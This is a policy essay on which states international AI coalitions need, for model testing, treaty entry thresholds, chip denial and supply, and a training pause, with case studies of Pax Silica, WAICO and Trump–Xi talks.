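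This arrangement requires the developer and the tester to trust each other. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless, while a tester with deep access to a model could leak its secrets. *Position* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides, and that current methods protect the testers' privacy especially poorly. The state with access also decides whether to run the test and how much of the result to share. A state that writes good tests can offer them in return for access, but it can't insist on getting it.

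### Three uses for the results

A coalition that tests models together to advance the science needs no particular member, because anyone competent can help improve testing methods. More institutes bring more ideas and more languages, and a weak contribution does little harm because the others can ignore it.

A coalition that tests models to inform national regulators needs the states that will act on the results. A regulator that could delay a model's sale needs results before launch for the version the developer intends to sell, so it also needs help from a state with early access to the model. In the Seoul series, France advises settling first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. A test won't protect anyone if no member is prepared to act on a bad score, though it may still be good science.

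**Recognising each other's tests.** If states accept one another's results, developers don't have to repeat the same test in each state. Suppose a developer sells in five states and each requires a test that costs 4, for a total of 20. If three of the states accept a single test, the developer pays 12, and each additional member saves it another 4. The coalition needs only states that trust each other's methods. Market rules that require tests would make this saving more valuable.

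Recognition is the hardest of these uses, because the members have to agree on details that change the score. In the third exercise, the Japanese institute reported a score of 28% for the open-weight model on 25 harmless tasks in English, and the Australian institute reported 12%, although they appear to have scored the same run. Two friendly governments whose institutes differ this much on harmless tasks aren't ready to rely on each other's tests of weapons risks. American secrecy is another obstacle, because a foreign regulator can hardly recognise a test it isn't allowed to see, and Axios reports that the US process for measuring advanced hacking abilities will be classified.

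### Should China take part?

China's models are a good reason to include China in joint testing. The American framework leaves out open models, so it seems to miss the ones that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Chinese companies would also have little reason to volunteer. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that."

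Other states can test a Chinese model without China's help once its developer has published the weights, but by then the weights can't be recalled. Only the developer or the Chinese government can give testers access before publication, so early tests of Chinese models need China's cooperation, just as early tests of American models need that of the United States. Chinese testers would also bring knowledge of the language and its slang to Mandarin tests, which Australia scored in the third exercise.

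The main objection is security. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain detailed questions and their correct answers. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack, and an attacker can use a report on successful jailbreaks to defeat the model's safeguards. Members might also share less with one another if a rival took part. Even for sharing among friendly states, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

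A partial answer is to share methods and withhold sensitive results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, distinguishes three audiences:

- The public gets the purpose of the test, the method and the margin of error, but nothing that would help an attacker.
- Trusted bodies, including the network's members, can get more sensitive details under suitable controls.
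- The developer gets the detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix.

As an outsider, China would receive the public version. Its institutes could still run the same kind of test on Chinese models before release and publish a summary. That would help the science, but foreign regulators would have to take China's word for the score, since they couldn't repeat a test whose questions they had never seen. Sharing methods can also do harm, because hackers could use a better way of drawing out a model's hacking skills.

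Fraud and leaks of personal data would be an easier place to start. The network took most of its tasks on these topics from public collections, so working on them with Chinese testers would reveal very little. Joint tests would also show whether the two sides can score the same behaviour in the same way, at much lower risk than starting with weapons.

Scientists have already cooperated more broadly than their governments. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out shared priorities for AI safety research and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect them, and secure ways for outsiders to examine models.

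The contributors argue that such research often benefits every country while giving up little competitive advantage, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. Agreement was easier because they were choosing what to study, and nobody had to hand over a model or a secret result. No single country was necessary for the agreement, though a host acceptable to both Americans and Chinese helped. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, organised the meetings behind both the 2026 document and its 2025 predecessor.

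## Starting with some states and recruiting the rest

A coalition can start without every state it needs. A pause in frontier training eventually needs the United States and China, but a smaller group could sign an agreement first and then try to bring them in. The founders may be unable to reach the goal by themselves, but they have to stay together long enough to give the missing states a reason to join.

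Founding states take a risk, because a country that bans frontier training while its rivals continue may give up an industry for nothing. Treaties reduce this risk with an entry threshold, a condition that the ratifying states must meet before the treaty binds any of them. The threshold can be a number of states, a share of output or emissions, or a list of named states. Negotiators use it to specify which states they think they need.

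### Three thresholds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based its threshold for taking effect on consumption. According to *Article 16*, from the UN's environment agency (UNEP), the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The ratifying states met this condition by 1 January 1989, the earliest date the treaty could take effect. A single state could have blocked it only if that state accounted for more than a third of the total consumption.

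The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This threshold named no country, but refusals by some countries gave others a veto. The United States had 36.1% of those emissions, so when it refused to ratify, the others had 63.9%. Russia could then block the treaty, because without its 17.4% the rest could reach only 46.5%. When Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out, Japan could block it too, because the rest could no longer reach 55% without Japan's 8.5%.

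The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol left other states in a good position to bargain. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that Japan and Canada then insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land and forests. Russia had a limit so loose that its emissions in 2005 were 28.7% below it, which left it with permits to sell. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's chances. Russia ratified that November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. The concessions brought in members but reduced what the treaty achieved.

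The nuclear test ban of 1996 has the most demanding threshold of the three. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a disarmament group's guide, explains that 44 named states must all ratify it. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty. India objected to the draft and blocked agreement in the Conference, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

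Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ones are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which Putin justified by citing the American failure to ratify, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

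| Treaty | Entry threshold | Who could block it alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of 1986 consumption | Anyone with over a third of consumption | In force on the first possible date |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Russia, and later Japan, once others had refused | In force after seven years |
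| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |

A demanding list protects early joiners, because none has to give up testing for good while a listed rival remains free to test. But it also lets every listed state hold out for something else. Egypt has no nuclear weapons, yet it argues that calls to bring the test ban into force must go together with disarmament by the nuclear powers and universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Reaching Critical Will, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*).

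The test ban has still done some good. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty is only part of the reason, since several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996, but its monitoring network is operating and the states that signed have kept to the ban. They can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

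Negotiators of an AI treaty should name only the necessary states as ones that must ratify it before it takes effect. A many-year pause on training would fail without China, so naming China would give it no new power, but naming a replaceable state would give that state a new veto. The test ban's drafters named every state on the Conference on Disarmament with a reactor, including many that were never likely to build a bomb. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to name every country with a large data centre.

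### Penalties and rewards for holdouts

A threshold protects founders but doesn't by itself make anyone join. The Montreal Protocol also banned members from trading the chemicals it controlled, or products containing them, with non-members. Each new member therefore left the remaining outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers. The threat was believable because production would have moved to countries outside the treaty without the ban, so members had their own reason to enforce it. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough.

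Rich members also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion to a common fund by July 2007. Developing countries had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as everyone else.

Montreal was an easy case in some ways. Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett's comparison with Kyoto leaves out the cost of compliance, which was lower under Montreal because the ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Barrett adds that the firms making the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. A developer that gives up frontier training has no similar replacement to sell.

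In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposes a club of countries that would each price carbon dioxide at or above an agreed minimum per tonne, through a tax or other means. Members would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods whose manufacture caused few emissions, because the tariff is meant to make countries join.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 countries and regions:

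- With no tariff, none of the 15 joined at any carbon price.
- At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 3% was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation.
- At $50, it took a tariff of about 5% to capture nearly all of them.
- At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, the highest that Nordhaus tried.

The American figures show why a small tariff can work. Suppose the other rich countries have joined at $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, the United States would be $7.0 billion a year better off outside the club and $1.2 billion worse off inside it, so it would stay out. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion a year outside and gain $35.5 billion inside. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders.

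At a target carbon price of $100 a tonne, cutting emissions costs so much that most countries would rather pay a moderate tariff. The club then has few members, so its tariff does little harm to countries outside it. At moderate tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. A coalition that sets too demanding a target can therefore achieve less, even if its penalties stay the same.

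Governments have not yet tried Nordhaus's plan, but economists are still developing the idea. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) proposes a general tariff of up to 10% on non-members, with higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

Rewards can destabilize a coalition because some members can gain by changing how the rewards are divided. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them could form a majority and take 110 each, leaving 80 for the third, and any new split could be overturned in the same way. The Montreal Protocol's fund was less vulnerable to this because it covered the costs of compliance instead of dividing a gain. A fund for AI could similarly compensate members for the chip sales they give up.

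### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't answer the tariffs with their own, and proposes changing trade law to forbid such retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) reply in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a promise not to retaliate isn't believable, because a country facing tariffs does better by retaliating.

Their model shows how many members a coalition then needs before the rest want to join. Suppose there are N identical states. Each gains F by leaving the common effort to others, and loses W for every state with which it has a trade war. If k other states have joined, a state that joins them has a trade war with the N − 1 − k states still outside. If it stays out, it has a trade war with the k members. It is better off joining when:

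W × k − W × (N − 1 − k) > F

which is the same as k > (N − 1) ÷ 2 + F ÷ (2W).

The right-hand side is the tipping point. It is always more than half of the other states, and it rises when the benefit of free-riding grows or when trade matters less. With five states and F = 3, the tipping point is 2.5 if W is 3, so three members are enough to bring in the other two. If W is 1, the tipping point is 3.5, so the coalition needs four members.

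Barrett and Dannenberg recommend setting the entry threshold at the tipping point, so that the treaty binds nobody until enough states have signed that the others will want to follow. If too few sign, the signatories have lost nothing.

An experiment tested this with students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. The students could vote to link trade to the common effort, which made both success and failure possible. In the version where trade mattered little, a student who contributed alone under the linked rules earned 2 points a round while the others earned 10. If all five contributed, each earned 14.

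When one vote was enough to adopt the linked rules, all 20 groups tried them, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. When the rules needed four votes and bound only those who voted for them, three-quarters of the groups adopted them, and those groups succeeded. In the version where trade mattered more, 19 of 20 groups tried the rules under each voting system. Four of the 19 failed to cooperate under the one-vote rule, and almost none failed under the four-vote rule. The participants were students rather than governments, but the result fits the treaties well. A threshold prevents coalitions from starting with too few members, though some then never start.

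### When penalties don't work

A threat to impose a penalty is believable only if the states making it can withstand the harm it would do to them. In 2003 the European Union threatened tariffs on American products, including Florida citrus, because the United States had broken trade rules by taxing imported steel. The United States dropped its steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett explains that the threat worked partly because the European tariffs would have hurt only their target.

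Kyoto's penalties were much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit when negotiating that period's targets. Other members could stop the offender from trading emission permits, but shutting out a large seller would raise the price for every buyer. Canada was 30% above its target in 2005, and its government gave up on meeting the target.

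Many sanctions have this problem. Nordhaus points out that European sanctions on Russian energy companies are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. Tougher sanctions also tend to be less believable because they cost more to impose. A state that refuses to sell chipmaking tools loses export income, and one that refuses to buy foreign AI services makes its own businesses less productive. A coalition can keep threatening such sanctions for years only if its voters accept these losses.

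Even a believable penalty fails if the gain from staying out is large enough. A penalty deters a state only if its cost, C, is greater than p × V, where p is the state's chance of winning and V is the value of winning. Suppose sanctions would cost a superpower 5% of its annual output for five years, or a quarter of one year's output. If it thinks superintelligence would be worth ten years' output, it will keep developing it unless it puts its chance of success below 2.5%. The Montreal Protocol never had to overcome such an incentive, because no country could hope to dominate the world by making refrigerants.

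### A coalition without the United States or China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with the two superpowers, which then press everyone else to join. In late 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed the reverse. Their agreement would begin with middle powers, meaning states that are influential but can't compete at the frontier by themselves. These states would use economic pressure to bring in the United States and China. The argument runs as follows:

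1. Middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence, and none of them can stop it alone.
2. If they do nothing, their best hope is to side with a superpower and trust it to respect their independence after it wins. That wouldn't help if the superpower lost control of its own AI.
3. Most middle powers therefore have an interest in preventing anyone from building superintelligence, including their allies.
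4. They sign an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
5. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
6. If a state goes on with dangerous research, all members respond together, in steps agreed in advance. They begin with tighter export controls, followed by targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
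7. As more states join, staying out costs more. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so both have a reason to do so and accept verification.

The agreement would also treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to self-defence.

The threshold is low enough to be reachable and doesn't require any particular state. On rough figures for 2025, the European Union and India together would just pass both tests, with about 21% of world output and 23% of world population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea would have well over a quarter of the output but only about 9% of the population. A group of rich democracies would therefore need some large developing countries, though a combination of others, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, could replace India.

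But the threshold measures output and population, while the first penalties depend on chips. A coalition could pass both tests without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and it would then have few important AI exports to withhold. Negotiators could require at least two of these four to join, which would give the coalition some control over the chip supply without giving any one of the four a veto.

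The threshold also looks low compared with Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping point, which is more than half of the other states when outsiders retaliate. The comparison is loose because real states aren't identical, but a coalition with 20% of world output would face an American economy with about 26%. The proposal relies on recruiting more members to close the gap, since each one makes the trade restrictions more costly for the states outside. Until enough states have joined, a superpower has little reason to give in.

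### Could Washington pick off the members?

The proposal assumes that members share the cost of retaliation. One critic replied in an online discussion that the United States could instead press members individually and make leaving early attractive. Losing $100 billion in trade would equal about 0.3% of American output but 5% of the output of a $2 trillion economy, roughly the size of Canada's. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects.

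One of the proposal's authors accepted the point and said there hadn't been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the main protection would be leaders' conviction. If they believe that even the best outcome of superintelligence is the end of their state's independence, no American offer will tempt them.

Heavy exit penalties might keep members in, but they would also deter states from signing. A government that believes in the coalition can lose the next election. A fund to compensate any member that Washington singles out would address the problem more directly, because it would spread the cost among members, whereas the proposal only assumes they will share it.

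Recent experience suggests that middle powers find it hard to act without a superpower even when little is at stake. Since 2023 they have led a series of summits on military AI, each ending in a non-binding document. More than 60 countries endorsed the second document, which the United States supported. Neither superpower endorsed the third, and 40 states had endorsed it by late February, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Alfour, who posted the middle-power proposal online, doubts that any single country would now lead such an effort.

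Members would also have to agree on which research should trigger each penalty, and they have few national laws to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that bans in the 20 jurisdictions mostly concern how people use AI, whereas the international debate on red lines is mainly about what AI can do. Only a few of the jurisdictions have bans covering the most severe dangers.

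### Living without American and Chinese AI

Most middle powers depend on technology from the countries they would be trying to coerce. The proposal's import restrictions would cut members' companies off from the best AI services at the start, and the US or China could cut off whatever remained. Companies that lost access would lobby their governments to leave the coalition.

Many governments may prefer the opposite strategy. Chatham House describes a scenario in which states commit to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises middle powers to protect their influence mainly by securing access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. A state would struggle to demand equal access to frontier models while helping to isolate the country that develops them.

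This dependence is only partial, however. Members could keep running open-weight models they had already downloaded on chips they already owned, which would limit the damage for a few years. The superpowers also depend on some middle powers, above all for chipmaking tools and memory. Leicht accepts that these states have real leverage but thinks using it would be economic suicide. By the proposal's reasoning, the economic harm would be justified when the alternative may be extinction or permanent rule by a foreign power. Only governments that already share this view of the danger will find that persuasive, and the plan also needs members to share it to prevent defections.

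### Pressure when superintelligence seems near

The same critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within two to five years, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. This is the p × V problem, and both p and V rise as the technology improves. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper behind the proposal, argues that once AI has automated most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, which would make the prize even larger.

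According to the proposal itself, complete economic isolation may then not be enough. In reply to the critic, one of the proposal's authors called the objection reasonable and said it was why the plan includes a right to self-defence. The author would be surprised if states set up the coalition so quickly that they never had to use any of the penalties. If time was short, economic measures might still slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working.

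The economic part of this reply is plausible. Withholding chipmaking tools and memory would slow a project even if its government refused to give in, though the delay would be short if it already had enough chips. The military part is much weaker, because both superpowers have nuclear weapons, while most possible members have none and rely on allies for protection, in many cases the United States. The plan therefore depends on starting years before a superpower thinks it is close to winning, while penalties can still outweigh what it expects to gain. Even with cheap substitutes and American support, Montreal's members needed about 16 months to bring their treaty into force. A coalition opposed by both superpowers would probably take longer.

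## When one coalition pursues several goals

Coalitions rarely keep to one goal. Governments that already meet to discuss chip exports soon also want to discuss safety rules or talks with China, because founding another organisation takes time. Pursuing several goals together works if they all need the same states, but it can fail if one goal needs a state whose presence would ruin another.

### Securing supply

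Many governments join chip coalitions to secure their own supply. Their coalition then needs at least one supplier at every stage of production, from minerals to finished chips. To deny chips to others, a coalition needs every supplier at just one stage of each production route.

A coalition's chip supply is secure when outsiders could not deny it chips, so securing supply is the reverse of denying chips to others. If the coalition has no supplier at some stage of production, outsiders control that whole stage and could cut its members off.

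One supplier may also be too small to meet the coalition's needs. If each member i can make qᵢ(s) units at stage s and needs dᵢ units, the members' total capacity, Σqᵢ(s), must be at least as large as their total need, Σdᵢ, at every stage. A new member that buys many chips but produces nothing therefore makes supply less secure.

South Korea, for example, is necessary at today's volumes even though the United States has its own memory maker, Micron. Micron has only 18% of the HBM market, while the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute. If demand for memory follows compute, Micron could meet about a quarter of American demand (18 ÷ 72). Taiwan is also necessary, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC's first Arizona plant could replace only part of its output.

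Minerals are a harder case. Taken literally, the rule makes China a necessary member of any coalition that wants a secure supply of gallium and germanium, because China dominates the supply of both. Replacing that supply would take new mines and refineries. The Stimson Center expects this to be slow and points to Japan, which has been trying to reduce its own dependence for 15 years.

### The goals compared

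| Goal | Necessary members today | Replaceable members | States whose membership would defeat the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to China | United States, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Taiwan, most transit states and data centre hosts | China |
| Secure chips for members | United States, Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, probably Japan, and China for some minerals | Other mineral producers, investors | None, though a supplier that might cut off the others adds little security |
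| Pause frontier training for more than about six months | United States, China | Individual chokepoint states | None |
| Set standards through market access | Usually none | Any large market, including the EU | A large market that joins only to weaken the rules |
| Verify a pause | United States, China, states that make or host many chips | Neutral inspectors and hosts | None |
| Test models before release | United States for American models, China for Chinese ones | All other testers | A rival, if the tests contain dangerous details |

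The first row assumes that American law can't replace the consent of allied governments.

The United States is necessary for every goal except standards, so an American refusal does more damage to the full set of goals than a refusal by any other state, including China.

Including China would defeat the first goal, because a coalition can hardly let China help decide how to keep chips from China. The third goal, a pause, requires China's membership, so no single membership list can serve both goals. A second agreement solves that part of the problem, because the United States can belong to a coalition that denies chips to China and also join a pause agreement that includes China.

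Separate agreements for chip denial and a training pause would still leave a conflict between the two goals. The United States would be holding back China's computing power under one agreement while asking China to stop training and admit inspectors under the other. A pause would also freeze the existing gap between the two countries, which chip denial has helped to widen, so Chinese leaders could reasonably see the pause as a way to make that gap permanent.

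The conflict comes from the choice of target, since a pause that included both countries would itself need to keep chips from outsiders.

### Pax Silica

The largest coalition for AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Supply is the main goal in its founding declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. They also support cooperation on policies that protect sensitive technologies, which could include denying them to others.

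Analysts disagree about which of these matters more. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes an attempt to build an economic order, of which denying China is only one part. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes a political and material perimeter. The declaration is vague enough to fit both readings, which has probably helped it attract signatures.

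ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a think tank timeline, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council counts eleven. Greece, India, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates had joined by April 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new signatories in one week in June, around a second summit in Washington. The European Commission signed for the EU, citing secure supply chains and opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

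The Atlantic Council thinks the State Department chose members for what they can supply. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and India has engineers and a growing mineral-processing industry. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring energy and money. Britain and Israel specialize in parts of chip design, and Sweden makes 5G equipment.

This covers most of the chain, but not its beginning. The Atlantic Council argues that Australia and India can't meet the members' mineral needs alone, and proposes a fund to build refineries in the countries that have the ore. Some candidate states are also missing from the coalition. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, mentions the absence of Canada and Mexico as a common criticism. Canada is one of the few producers of germanium outside China, so a supply coalition has a better reason to recruit it than to recruit several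 of the signatories.

**Denial.** Pax Silica is not a sufficient coalition for denying chips to China, even though all four states in the first row of the table have signed it. The Netherlands agreed to help supply its partners, but not to stop supplying China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June, the same week the Dutch were lobbying there against the bill that would let the United States block ASML's sales to China.

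Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates matter to the goal of denial in a different way, because companies can resell chips or rent them out from there. The AI diffusion rule limited chip sales to all three, and the Atlantic Council reports that they resented it. Pax Silica treats them as partners, which may make them more willing to police resale. Partnership also gives them a claim to more chips, which then need to be monitored.

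**Diplomacy.** Some signatories mainly add to the count, which is useful because a declaration with 25 names looks less like an American demand than one with seven. But the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington complains that the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague. Nobody can judge the list until the US government decides what it is for, since a state that is a fair choice for one purpose can be a puzzling choice for another.

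### Taiwan and the inner group

Taiwan, the most important chipmaker, has still not signed Pax Silica. It endorsed the grouping in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 and attended the June summit as a non-signatory, according to Focus Taiwan's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席 「AI革命の重要な担い手」＝米国務省* (2026). Bean still counts Taiwan as part of the grouping. Taiwan also did not sign the declaration that an inner group signed in November.

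Taiwan's missing signature hardly affects chip supply. TSMC already sells most of its advanced chips to American companies, and Taiwan's government has every reason to keep those companies interested in its safety. Signing would also annoy Beijing. Taiwan's signature would matter more in a binding agreement that required members to share chips in a shortage or refuse a customer, because without it Taiwan would not be bound by the rules everyone else relied on.

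The inner group met in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten governments signed a further declaration there: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (Israel National News, 2026) lists preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective, alongside diversifying supply. The group will set up five working groups, including one on technology security.

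This is closer to denial than anything in the first declaration, although it doesn't name China. The ten don't include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which is a necessary member for denial. They do include Japan and South Korea, so they could still coordinate controls on memory and some tools. A group for denial should be smaller than a group for supply, but it has to include the states that denial requires, and willingness to sign in November was a poor way to identify them.

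In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be less than 1% of the $32 billion that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene needs, so the fund can matter only if it attracts much larger private investments.

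One project meant to improve supply could easily be used for denial too. In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million for a winning bidder. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to pick out risky cargo, and speed up shipments from trusted companies. A chipmaker would get its parts sooner, and customs officers could use the same records to spot a crate of AI servers with a false destination, though they would still need legal authority to stop it.

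Pax Silica has also taken up regulation. At the June summit, governments could sign a separate AI Opportunity Statement, and 35 countries had done so by August. MLex describes it as a commitment to growth over strict AI rules. This makes the coalition poorly suited to be a standards club. The Atlantic Council hopes that Pax Silica can become a common regulatory zone, and shared technical rules would make it easier for members to sell to one another. But a coalition that recruits governments by promising light regulation can't easily ask them later to shut unsafe models out of their markets.

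### China's broader organisation

China has opted for a broad coalition. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which almost any government could accept.

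Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South, the poorer countries that have had little say over AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as telling the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

The six founders named above have about a quarter of the world's people, but hardly any large AI data centres outside China. WAICO is therefore well suited to training officials, spreading Chinese models and technical standards, and giving its members a common position at the UN. China gains customers and votes, while a country such as Laos gets help that no American grouping has offered it on the same terms.

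WAICO can't pause frontier training, because the United States isn't a member. It also can't supply its members with chips in the quantities frontier AI requires. Its members could withhold minerals from the West, but China already holds most of that power and can use it without an organisation. As a standards club, WAICO would have a large market, but the Chinese part does little to spread rules abroad.

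Broad membership could become more valuable after the superpowers reach a deal. A long pause eventually needs almost every country, and some governments might more readily accept rules written in Washington and Beijing if those rules came through a body they had helped to found. The reverse holds for Pax Silica's members. Guterres's principle is a good one for that later stage, but giving every nation a seat at the start would slow an agreement that two governments have to make first.

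### Must states choose?

Under a draft American letter from August 2026, states would have to choose between the US and Chinese groupings. Kazakhstan has a place in both, so the demand would affect it directly.

Such a rule makes sense for denial if members share secrets, such as the names of suspected smugglers or plans for new controls. Kazakhstan makes no advanced chips or chipmaking tools, so it can't close a supply route by itself. It could matter as a transit state because it borders both China and Russia, but Washington would get better customs cooperation by keeping close ties with it than by excluding it.

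Exclusivity mostly hurts a coalition's supply. Pax Silica is short of minerals, and a mine that sells to China can also sell to South Korea. Forcing mineral-rich countries to choose between it and China could leave the coalition with fewer suppliers.

The strongest reason to leave such states alone is verification, because a state with ties to both powers is a natural neutral host. Kazakhstan has relevant experience. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and since 2019 it has hosted a reserve of reactor fuel for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other states could do the same job, so Kazakhstan isn't necessary. But if every state obeyed the letter, few neutral hosts would remain.

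### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their September meeting in Washington produced the incident channel. They also agreed there to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They made no binding agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as reporting "no specific new AI developments".

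They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not settled on a definition. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

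None of this limits training, and neither side has promised inspections. To agree on a pause, the two leaders would have to define what must stop. They have not defined superintelligence, so they are far from agreeing on a limit on training operations or a test of ability.

The Shenzhen meeting also showed that the United States, like China, is a necessary member that might refuse. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Praising restraint is easier for the country that is behind, so Xi's words don't prove that China would stop. But American advocates of a pause have to persuade their own government as well as Beijing.

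The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over export controls was unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Despite the curbs, the two leaders met and agreed on their general statements about AI.

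### Leverage or trust?

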